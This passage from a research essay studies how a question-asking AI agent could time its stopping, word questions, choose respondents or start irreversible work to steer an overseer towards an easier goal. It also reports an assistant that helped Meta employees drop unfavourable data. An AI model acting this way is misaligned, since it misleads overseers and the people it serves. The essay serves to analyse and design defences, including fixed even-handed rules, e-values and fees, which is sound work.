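Take entrenchment first. Suppose that each further step of reasoning moves a model's probability for easy away from 0.5 by a tenth of its current distance from 0.5. This is close to the average slope for opinions. The first answer takes the model to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances. Eight more steps of reasoning, without any new answers, take it to

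$$0.5 \pm 0.1\times1.1^{8} = 0.714 \text{ or } 0.286$$

If the model always continues, its probability for easy still averages 0.5. But if it continues from 0.6 and stops at 0.4, the average is (0.714 + 0.4)/2, or about 0.56. Reaching a probability of 0.69 should require a lead of two answers, but an overseer who demands 0.69 would get it after seven steps of reasoning, without a second answer.

With this timing, the agent stops after bad news and continues after good news, which is the reverse of the suspect policy. The suspect policy benefits the agent if the model instead overreacts to answers. Some of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested without reasoning identified the most likely protein but gave it too much probability, and others gave it too little.

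Suppose a model treats answers as 75 per cent accurate when they are really 60 per cent accurate. A first "easy" takes it to 0.75. The next answer will take it to 0.9 or back to 0.5, and since "easy" has only a 52 per cent chance of coming up again, the average is

$$0.52\times0.9+0.48\times0.5=0.708$$

On average, asking again would lower the model's probability for "easy", so an agent that wants that probability to be high should stop asking. Over nine questions, the suspect policy raises the average probability from 0.50 to 0.57.

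So to predict which stopping rule would benefit a model, we would need to know how it responds to real people's answers, not just that its beliefs drift. The three experiments above didn't measure that. They also give no evidence that any model anticipates its own drift or uses it.

### How do assistants decide that they know enough?

Some designs let the model decide when to stop asking. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR, a system that learns household preferences. Before each question, a language model lists the preferences that the conversation hasn't settled, then judges whether it has enough information to write down everything the user wants. If it does, it outputs a code that ends the questions. Otherwise, it asks another, up to a fixed limit. Once the questions end, the model turns the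 conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

CLIPR did well compared with other methods. On one of three sets of ambiguous requests, it chose the user's preferred action 83 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for an earlier method that also asks open-ended questions. It can recover if it stops asking too soon, because users accept or reject its later decisions. If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask more questions and revise its rules, and it keeps a revision only if accuracy on past decisions doesn't fall. This check uses the user's verdicts, so it can reveal a gap that the model's assessment of its own knowledge missed. In the main experiments, however, the researchers simulated those verdicts from known answers.

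Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested whether models can tell how much information they are missing. They wrote problems in mathematics, logic, biology and medicine and removed a known number of facts, which a model could ask for one at a time. This let them check whether a model had enough information when it stopped, separately from whether its answer was right. The two can differ because a model can guess correctly. In an earlier medical test, a medium-sized model answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly without asking anything.

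The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always detected that the logic problems were missing information. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. The models that kept asking for longer tended to do better, especially on problems with more missing facts.

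A model may even stop before asking questions it has already identified. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 turn vague requests into database queries, and a simulated user answered its questions. When they told it to plan its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident and wrote the query without deciding that the remaining questions were irrelevant.

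Stopping early lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers kept only tasks that it could solve once it had all the clarifications. When they told it to ask two questions, 64.9 per cent of its queries gave the right result, compared with 88.9 per cent when they told it to ask ten. But only about five of the ten questions addressed a real ambiguity, while three concerned unimportant details and two had no answer.

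They then kept the planned questions in a list outside the model and blocked the final query until the list was empty. The model could still drop a question, but it had to do so explicitly. The change raised the share of ambiguities it asked about from 80.8 to 87.5 per cent.

### Does ending the conversation early explain poor results?

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents CoShop, a test in which an assistant talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The shopper has a particular item in mind but doesn't start with an opinion on every feature. Some preferences emerge when the assistant asks, but others emerge only when it shows an example or explains something technical.

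The researchers found that gpt-5.2 ended 37 per cent of conversations after two turns. They describe this as an "execution bias", in which larger models are too cautious about taking up the user's time and try to do more of the work alone. No model brought out more than 54 per cent of shoppers' preferences in any of the three catalogues:

| Model | Median number of turns | Preferences known at the end: clothes | Films | Books |
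|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.0 | 54% | 40% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0 | 48% | 21% | 19% |
| gpt-5.2 | 2.7 | 46% | 28% | 24% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 3.7 | 36% | 24% | 25% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 5.0 | 31% | 19% | 18% |

Stopping early seems to be only part of the problem, since Claude Haiku 4.5 usually used all five turns in the table and still learned less than gpt-5.2. The models rarely, if ever, gave the technical explanations that some preferences required, and a fifth of gpt-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. Every model's prompt also included a reminder that the user's attention was limited, so some of the caution may have come from the instructions.

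Although more reasoning fixed the arithmetic, it doesn't seem to fix the decision about when to stop asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Their system weighs asking against acting at every turn. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

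### Models also ask when they needn't

Other experiments found the opposite fault. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues gave models pairs of similar problems. Both problems in a pair left something open, such as one person's ranking of two flats, but it affected the decision in only one of them. GPT-6-Astra made most of its mistakes when it already had enough information to act, as did Claude Sonnet 5, with 468 of its 551 mistakes on the same tasks.

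These needless questions depended partly on how the researchers asked for the reply. In a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6-Astra made both decisions correctly in 77 per cent of pairs under the original instructions and in 98 per cent when the instructions spelled out what a reply should contain, with the problems unchanged. A measured stopping rate may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

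Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied agents that keep consulting a source after it has stopped being useful. They gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. After each search, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. When the tool was broken, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, yet most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 received five useless results in a row, and it answered at that point on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it was right on 114.

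To test whether the agents stopped because useless results had piled up, the researchers compared two groups of conversations at the same step. In the first group, every result so far had been useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that stops because of accumulated useless results should stop more often in the first group, but the four open-weight models they tested stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often there. When software forced an answer after five useless results in a row, the stopping rate was 33 to 37 points higher in the first group.

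Telling the three smaller models how many actions they had left made them answer, but mostly on the last action. Doubling the limit from eight actions to sixteen moved the answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

*DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites similar findings from other work. In 76.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. In another experiment, models sometimes used superficial cues, such as the number of turns, to decide when to stop.

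A model can therefore have an accurate posterior without having a sensible stopping rule. The newest models in these studies, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all still make mistakes about when to ask or stop. The evidence on belief drift is older or comes from smaller models, so it is a weaker guide to current models.

### Do agents help people select favourable data?

An agent could bias a conclusion for someone else's benefit as well as its own. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps Meta employees with A/B tests. "In a number of sessions" where employees wanted a positive result, the assistant suggested ways to get one, such as leaving out the days with unfavourable readings. One employee asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Another asked for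 valid reasons to remove a date that prevented a significant result.

Meta designed the assistant so that it couldn't invent numbers. The language model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary software calculates every figure in the reports. That prevents arithmetic errors but not a biased choice of what to calculate. Similarly, honest answers don't rule out the suspect policy.

Leaving out bad days is worse than optional stopping, though, because a reader who sees only the remaining data can't calculate the right posterior. Meta now audits finished sessions for such exclusions, for searches across many measures or time periods, and for proposals to extend an experiment after seeing its results, which is optional stopping in the ordinary sense.

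Daley and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. They compare the behaviour to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The assistant was trying to please an employee who had a stake in the result. This shows that a model will sometimes help skew the evidence towards a conclusion, but not that it would do so to get itself an easier task.

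### How could we test for self-serving stopping?

An assistant may ask too few questions to save the user's time, because it underestimates what it is missing, or because it has lost track of its plan. Any of these could happen regardless of which goal the answers favour. No published study appears to test whether language models stop asking *because* the answers favour an easy goal. The experiments on premature stopping didn't vary which of two possible goals would be easier for the model, so they can't settle the question.

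The running example can be used to test whether the answer a model receives affects when it stops asking. The model asks its first question about which of two goals a simulated person wants. The experimenter then makes two copies of the conversation, with the person answering "easy" in one and "hard" in the other. A model that knows the answers are 60 per cent accurate should now be 60 per cent sure in both copies, though of different goals. It has also asked the same number of questions in both and has the same number left. The experimenter repeats this many times and compares how often the model stops after each answer.

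The rules below would produce quite different results:

| Stopping rule | Stops after a first "easy" | Stops after a first "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask nine questions | 0% | 0% |
| Stop once either goal reaches 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Best rule with equal stakes and a cost of 0.01 per question | 0% | 0% |
| Suspect policy | 100% | 0% |
| Continue only while "easy" is ahead | 0% | 100% |

If a model stops asking in order to save the person's time, it may stop often or rarely, but it should stop equally often in both columns. The experimenter should look for a difference in either direction, because the last rule is the one that benefits the model if its beliefs are entrenched.

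The hardest part is making one goal easier without giving the model a good reason to favour it. If the model always succeeds at the easy goal but succeeds at the hard one only one time in ten, even a model that acts only in the person's interest should lean heavily towards the easy goal, for the same reason as with payoffs of 10 and 1. The two goals should therefore matter equally to the person, and the model should be able to achieve both reliably, but the hard goal should take more work, say fifty steps instead of five. The person should also receive the result at the same time either way, so that choosing the easy goal doesn't save them any waiting.

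The wording of the goals could also affect when a model stops asking. It might stop sooner when the goal is "tidy the files" than when it is "rewrite the files", regardless of how much work each involves. To control for this, the experimenter can make each goal the easy one in half of the conversations and run a comparison in which both take the same amount of work. Zhang and colleagues found that deadlines can drive stopping, so both copies should give the model the same information about how many questions remain.

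The experimenter also needs to know what the model believes, and could ask for its probability in a separate copy of the conversation, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, so that the question doesn't affect the model's next move. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to easy after the answer "easy", but only 0.6 to hard after "hard". Stopping more often after "easy" might be a reasonable response to a biased belief. Comparing only conversations with equal reported confidence would help separate biased stopping from biased updating.

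Training would allow a more direct test of the theory. The experimenter could train one copy of a model on what the simulated person really wants, a second on the goal it has adopted when the questions end, and a third on whether an overseer approves the easy goal at a threshold of 0.6. The easy goal has to give the second copy more reward than the hard one. The first copy should learn to treat both answers alike, while the other two should learn to stop after "easy" and continue after "hard". It would be more surprising if a model without this training also stopped more often after "easy", and would suggest a general tendency to avoid work.

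A small difference in how often a model stops after each answer would have a modest effect on the people involved. Suppose a model stops 60 per cent of the time after a first "easy" and 40 per cent after a first "hard", and otherwise asks all nine questions and follows the majority. It then pursues the wrong goal for 37 per cent of people who want hard and 30 per cent of people who want easy. If it stopped half the time in both cases, it would pursue the wrong goal for 33 per cent of each group.

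The experimenter would need about 100 conversations with each first answer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size with an ordinary significance test. They should choose that number before they start, because otherwise the study would also have an optional stopping problem.

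## What does a stopping rule fixed in advance prevent, and what does it leave open?

An overseer can take the same precaution with a reward learner by using a *fixed stopping rule*, which determines when the questions end. Someone sets the rule before hearing the first answer, and the agent can't change it. The rule can set the number of questions, or it can depend on the answers. For example, "Stop when either goal leads by two" is a fixed rule as long as the agent has to follow it.

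Under a fixed rule, the record of answers the overseer reads depends only on the rule and the person's answers. Neither changes with the agent's interests, whether the easy goal is worth 1 to the agent or 1,000. A majority-rule learner that must ask exactly five questions adopts the easy goal for 31.7 per cent of the people who want the hard one, compared with 58.8 per cent under the suspect policy. The learner would still score more if "easy" won more often, but it can't make that happen by choosing when to stop.

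### A fixed rule can still be biased

Suppose a developer writes the suspect policy into the software, so that the questions always end the first time "easy" leads. The agent can no longer choose when to stop, but "easy" still finishes ahead for 58.8 per cent of the people who want hard. A rule is *even-handed* if swapping "easy" and "hard" throughout a record never changes whether the questions stop there. The suspect policy is now fixed but not even-handed, because it stops after a first "easy" and continues after a first "hard".

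Even-handed rules don't help much if the agent can choose among them. "Ask one question" and "ask nine questions" are both even-handed, but an agent that picks between them after the first answer can stop if the answer is "easy" and continue to nine questions if it is "hard". It then adopts easy for 50 per cent of the people who want hard.

Making the agent choose when to stop before it hears the first answer isn't always enough either. If it has read old messages that reveal what each person wants, it can ask each person who wants hard one question and each person who wants easy nine. It then adopts easy for 40 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second, or 57 per cent overall, although only half the people want easy.

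The overseer therefore needs a rule that is both fixed and even-handed. If answers are equally accurate for both goals, such a rule produces the wrong goal equally often for both groups of people:

| Rule | Wrong goal when the person wants hard | Wrong goal when the person wants easy | Average questions when the person wants hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask five | 31.7% | 31.7% | 5 |
| Always ask nine | 26.7% | 26.7% | 9 |
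| Stop when either goal leads by two | 30.8% | 30.8% | 3.8 |
| Suspect policy | 58.8% | 11.8% | 5.0 |

The figures for a lead of two apply when there is no limit on questions. With a limit of nine, they change only slightly, to 31.3 per cent and 3.7 questions.

When the person wants hard, the suspect policy asks as many questions on average as the rule of always asking five, but it is wrong nearly twice as often. The extra errors come from stopping at the wrong moments, not from asking too few questions.

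### Wald's sequential test

Stopping at a lead of two is slightly more accurate than asking five questions and takes about one question fewer. It is an example of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The tester first chooses two acceptable error rates. Here α is the chance of picking easy when the person wants hard, and β is the chance of picking hard when the person wants easy. After each answer, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio for easy and continues as long as it stays between

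$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

If both error rates are 30.8 per cent, these limits are 0.44 and 2.25, which correspond to a lead of two for either side.

We can check the error rate using calibration. Every run ends with odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of the winning goal, so the winning goal is wrong in 1/3.25 of runs, or 30.8 per cent. We can calculate the average number of questions from how fast the lead grows. Each answer increases the true goal's lead by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The true goal finishes two ahead in 69.2 per cent of runs and two behind in the rest, so its average final lead is 0.77. Dividing this by 0.2 gives an average of 3.8 questions per run.

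The saving in questions grows as the tester demands more accuracy. Stopping at a lead of three gives the wrong answer 22.9 per cent of the time and takes 8.1 questions on average. A test with a fixed number of questions would need thirteen to be as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

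An overseer can take the stopping decision away from the agent without wasting people's time. In the assistance game with equal stakes and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the best rule was to stop at a lead of three, or at a lead of two with one question left. That rule treats both answers alike, and the overseer could fix it in advance. She would lose something only if the agent knew relevant facts outside the record, such as that the person being asked is in a hurry.

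Other fields also accept stopping rules that respond to the data if researchers plan them. Draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists possible uses of Bayesian calculations in clinical trials, including deciding when to run interim analyses. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes that researchers who experiment on AI agents publish their plans before collecting data. A plan may have several stages. For example, researchers may promise to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 per cent, but they have to write down that promise before they see the pilot results.

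### Why would a Bayesian overseer care about the rule?

A noninformative stopping rule doesn't change the posterior, but Gandenberger argues that a Bayesian overseer often still has reason to insist on one rule over another, because her response to one rule affects which rules people use later. If she approves whatever passes her threshold, she encourages agents to stop as soon as they reach it.

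In his model, the overseer announces in advance the likelihood ratio she requires under each of two stopping rules. Under the first, the agent asks a fixed number of questions. Under the second, self-serving rule, it keeps asking until it reaches a target of its choice or a maximum number of questions. The agent then picks the rule that gives it the better chance of approval. The overseer *penalises* the self-serving rule if she requires a higher ratio under it.

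Gandenberger proves that she may always do this, and that she must if

$$\Delta_0 \times P \times W > \Delta_a$$

Here Δ₀ is how much the self-serving rule raises the chance of approval when approval would be a mistake, and Δₐ is how much it raises the chance of approval when approval would be right. *P* is the prior odds that approval would be a mistake. *W* is how much she gains by avoiding a wrong approval, divided by how much she gains from a right one.

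We can apply this to the overseer who gains 2 from a right approval and loses 3 from a wrong one, so *W* is 1.5. The prior odds are even, so *P* is 1. Suppose the fixed option is five questions, the self-serving one is the suspect policy, with up to nine, and she approves under either if "easy" is ahead. The suspect policy raises the chance of approval from 31.7 to 58.8 per cent when the person wants hard, and from 68.3 to 88.2 per cent when the person wants easy. The left side is then 0.271 × 1.5 = 0.41 and the right side is 0.20, so she must penalise the suspect policy. On average, she gains 0.21 from the five questions and nothing from the suspect policy.

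The condition can fail if a single answer moves the evidence far past the threshold. Suppose nine answers in ten are right and the fixed option is to ask one question. The suspect policy then adds only about 1 percentage point to the wrong approvals and 10 points to the right ones, so the overseer does better by allowing it. A penalty is still always permissible, because she could impose one too small to change the agent's choice.

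When the condition holds, she can also refuse to consider the self-serving rule. Gandenberger sees this as a partial Bayesian justification for the common practice of disallowing such trials. But he compares the two options at the same threshold, and refusal isn't always her best response if she can change the threshold. If she withdraws the five-question option and lets the agent ask up to nine questions, but requires a lead of three, she gains 0.32.

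### Why she has to commit beforehand

An overseer's threat to refuse approval has the same problem as a strict threshold. Once the agent has used the self-serving rule and brought her an honest record in which "easy" leads by two, she does better by approving, so the agent has no reason to believe the threat. Philosophers call this a paradox of deterrence, and Gandenberger avoids it by assuming that the overseer is bound by the thresholds she announced.

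Repeated dealings can have a similar effect if agents can see how she treats each case and learn from it. An overseer of AI systems is often in this position, since one model may question thousands of people. If developers train the model on her decisions, each self-serving record she approves makes another more likely.

In Gandenberger's most extreme example, the only survivor of an apocalypse has the disease that the drug is meant to treat. She finds a supply of the drug and a report of a trial that the scientist stopped at a favourable moment. Gandenberger thinks she should ignore the stopping rule because nobody is left to learn from her decision. He admits that this may seem counterintuitive, but he thinks the standard arguments for Bayes' rule and the likelihood principle support it. He thinks the best argument for attending to stopping rules is that dishonest experimenters could otherwise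 mislead us, which isn't a concern when no experimenters are left.

The argument also assumes that the overseer knows which rule the agent used. A scientist could lie about this, and a language model's stopping rule may not be written down. It is safer to have separate software count the answers and end the questioning. Li, Gong and colleagues did something similar when they blocked a model's final query until it had dealt with every planned question.

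### An overseer who can ask the person herself

The overseer may not need to control the agent's stopping rule if she can gather evidence too. Brocas and Carrillo consider a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth after the leader stops. In their model, a cautious option is always worth 1 to her. If she must be at least 60% confident in a bold option to choose it, that option is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, when it is right and nothing when it is wrong.

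Suppose that learning the truth costs her 0.2. She can then be sure of 1.67 − 0.2 = 1.47. Approving the easy goal at a posterior of μ is worth μ/0.6, which is less than 1.47 unless μ is at least 0.88. If the agent stops at 0.6, she will therefore pay to find out what the person wants, and the agent loses its advantage. Its best response is to continue until the posterior reaches

$$1-0.6\times0.2=0.88$$

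With a prior of 0.5, the agent's chance of approval falls from 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 to 0.5/0.88 = 0.57. When the person wants hard, it falls from 67 to 14 per cent. The overseer's average payoff rises from 1.11 to 1.55, close to the 1.67 she would get if she always knew the truth. She never has to give up the 0.2, because the possibility that she might is enough to keep the agent asking.

This remedy needs no commitment, since buying the evidence is in her interest if the agent stops too soon. But if the price is 0.67 or more, she never buys, and the agent can stop at 0.6 as before. If an assistant works for one person, the overseer could perhaps telephone that person, but getting evidence would be much harder for someone who oversees millions of conversations.

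Brocas and Carrillo also suggest, without working it out, that having leaders with opposite interests might reduce the advantage. If two agents each gained from a different goal, either could keep asking when the other wanted to stop.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever the agent stops

Another approach lets the agent stop at any time and uses a measure of evidence that accounts for this. One such measure, the *e-value*, is a nonnegative score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

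In the running example, let the hypothesis be that the person wants hard, and start the bettor with £1. Each "easy" multiplies the money by 1.5, and each "hard" divides it by 1.5. If the person does want hard, the average multiplier is

$$0.4\times1.5+0.6\times\tfrac{1}{1.5}=1$$

so the game is fair. The bettor's money is just the likelihood ratio for easy. An *e-process* is a running score that is an e-value at every possible stopping time, and this one qualifies.

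*Ville's inequality*, published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, limits how often such a bettor can get rich. If M is the money and *b* is any target above 1, then

$$P(M \text{ ever reaches } b)\le\frac{1}{b}$$

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching £*b*. The money still averages at most £1, so the bettor reaches £*b* in at most one run out of *b*. This gives the earlier guarantee that an overseer who demands a likelihood ratio of 20 approves wrongly at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the stopping rule.

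The guarantee can require the person to answer many questions. If 60 per cent of answers are right, reaching a ratio of 20 requires a lead of eight, which takes 40 questions on average even if the person wants easy. If 90 per cent were right, a lead of two would be enough, which would take 2.5 questions on average.

A tester who fixes a maximum number of observations in advance can use a lower threshold and still keep false alarms below 5 per cent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a tester uses up to 150 yes-or-no observations to decide whether the true rate of "yes" is 50 or 60 per cent. With a threshold of 20, false alarms occur in only 2.95 per cent of runs, and the test detects a true rate of 60 per cent in 64 per cent of runs. If the tester commits to stopping by the 150th observation, the threshold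 can drop to about 13.2, which raises false alarms to 4.99 per cent and detections to 71 per cent. If the tester continues past 150 with the lower threshold, false alarms can exceed 5 per cent.

De la Peña and colleagues derive exactly where the unused allowance goes. When there is no real effect, the bettor's money averages £1. With the threshold at 20, runs that reach it contribute 59p to that average, plus another 5p from overshooting it. The remaining 36p comes from runs that are still below the threshold after 150 observations. This share equals the test's 36 per cent chance of missing a real effect.

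E-values can also protect an overseer who doesn't know how accurate the answers are. Suppose each "easy" multiplies the bettor's money by 1.2 and each "hard" multiplies it by 0.8. If the person wants hard and is right at least half the time, the average multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies without assuming 60 per cent accuracy. This protection fails if people tend to say "easy" regardless of which they want, or if they repeat their mistakes. Seventeen repetitions of one wrong "easy" would take the money past £20.

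### Can the overseer make a bad request unprofitable?

An e-value can also determine how much to reward the agent. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that ordinary tests don't discourage a company from running a trial of a drug it knows is a placebo. If the error rate is 5 per cent and approval is worth more than twenty times the cost of the trial, the company profits on average from trying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proposed basing the reward on e-values, so that a company can't expect to profit from testing a drug it knows doesn't work.

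That work mostly concerned a single set of data. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) lets the agent stop whenever it chooses. The agent pays an entry fee and, when it stops, gets a reward that depends on the evidence at that point. The paper proves that an agent whose claim is false cannot expect a profit under any stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-process.

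Suppose approval is worth 10 to the agent. By Ville's inequality, an agent that knows the person wants hard expects at most 10/*b* from trying to reach a likelihood ratio of *b*. If the overseer requires a ratio of 20, a fee of 0.5 removes the profit. If she requires only 1.5, which corresponds to the threshold of 0.6 in the running example, the fee has to be 6.67. A developer could apply the fee in training by subtracting it from the agent's reward whenever it asks for approval.

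The overseer can also divide the reward into stages. With a fee of 1, she could allow a limited trial worth 1 to the agent when the ratio reaches 2, and full approval worth another 10 when it reaches 20. An agent that knows the person wants hard expects at most 1/2 + 10/20 = 1 from the two stages, which is no more than the fee, so it still can't profit on average.

Chugg and colleagues describe the guarantee as putting the principal's protection ahead of the agent's interests. The guarantee doesn't give the overseer the evidence she misses when an agent stops early. At a threshold of 0.6, an agent that thinks easy and hard are equally likely would pay the fee of 6.67, because it expects 8.33 from approval, and it would still stop at the first "easy".

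### Learning from what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the incentive from the learning process itself. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now, so the agent could write the function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function somebody *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

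To construct such a process, the designer picks a default policy π₀, which the agent doesn't have to follow. The reward function is the one that the original learning process ρ would have produced under that policy. In an environment μ, its probability is

$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the process is uninfluenceable.

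For the majority-rule learner, the default policy could be to ask all nine questions. The agent's goal is then whichever one would have won after nine answers, even if it stops after one. After a first "easy", the chance that "easy" would win is 66 per cent, so an agent that stops there and pursues easy expects 6.6 instead of 10. If it asks the other eight questions, it will know which goal to pursue and expects 6.9, so stopping early now lowers its expected score.

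The comparison agent in the grid experiment with the mother and father worked this way. Its default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so its reward function was always the one she would name. It therefore earned more true reward than the standard agent in three of the four experiments, and the same amount in the fourth, where the parents always agreed.

Armstrong and colleagues judged both agents by the mother's answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether she was the right person to ask. A poor default policy can make an uninfluenceable process as biased as a riggable one. If the designer chose the suspect policy as the default, the majority-rule learner would get the easy goal 73.5 per cent of the time and could do nothing to change that. The default has to be even-handed for the same reason a fixed stopping rule does.

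The agent also has to work out what the person would have said. In two of the grid experiments, it knew this from the start. An assistant with a real user has to ask or predict, and its predictions may be wrong.

### What the agent can still do

Even a fixed, impartial rule controls only when the questions end. The agent may still choose the questions, and if it finds a wording that makes eight people in ten say "easy" regardless of what they want, nine compulsory questions will put "easy" ahead 98 per cent of the time. It may also choose whom to ask, like the child who asks the mother because she will say "banker". Asking can also change the person's mind, for example if each question emphasizes how long the hard goal would take. And the agent can make further questions impractical by tiring the person out or starting work that nobody can undo.

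The overseer can fix some of these choices in advance too, but the number of choices grows quickly. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number just mentioned. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring and others the reverse.

Researchers can also try many versions privately and register only the one that worked, so her template asks them to disclose their pilot tests. Similarly, a reward learner could chat with the person first and start the official questions only when the chat suggests "easy". The overseer therefore needs a record of the whole conversation. The overseer also has to decide what happens if the questions end early. An unfinished set shouldn't count as approval or let the agent start again, because the agent could then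 abandon any set that was going badly.

The price of further evidence matters even if the overseer can ask the person directly. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, an agent that raised this price from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower the posterior it had to reach from 0.88 to 0.70 and raise its chance of approval from 57 to 71 per cent.
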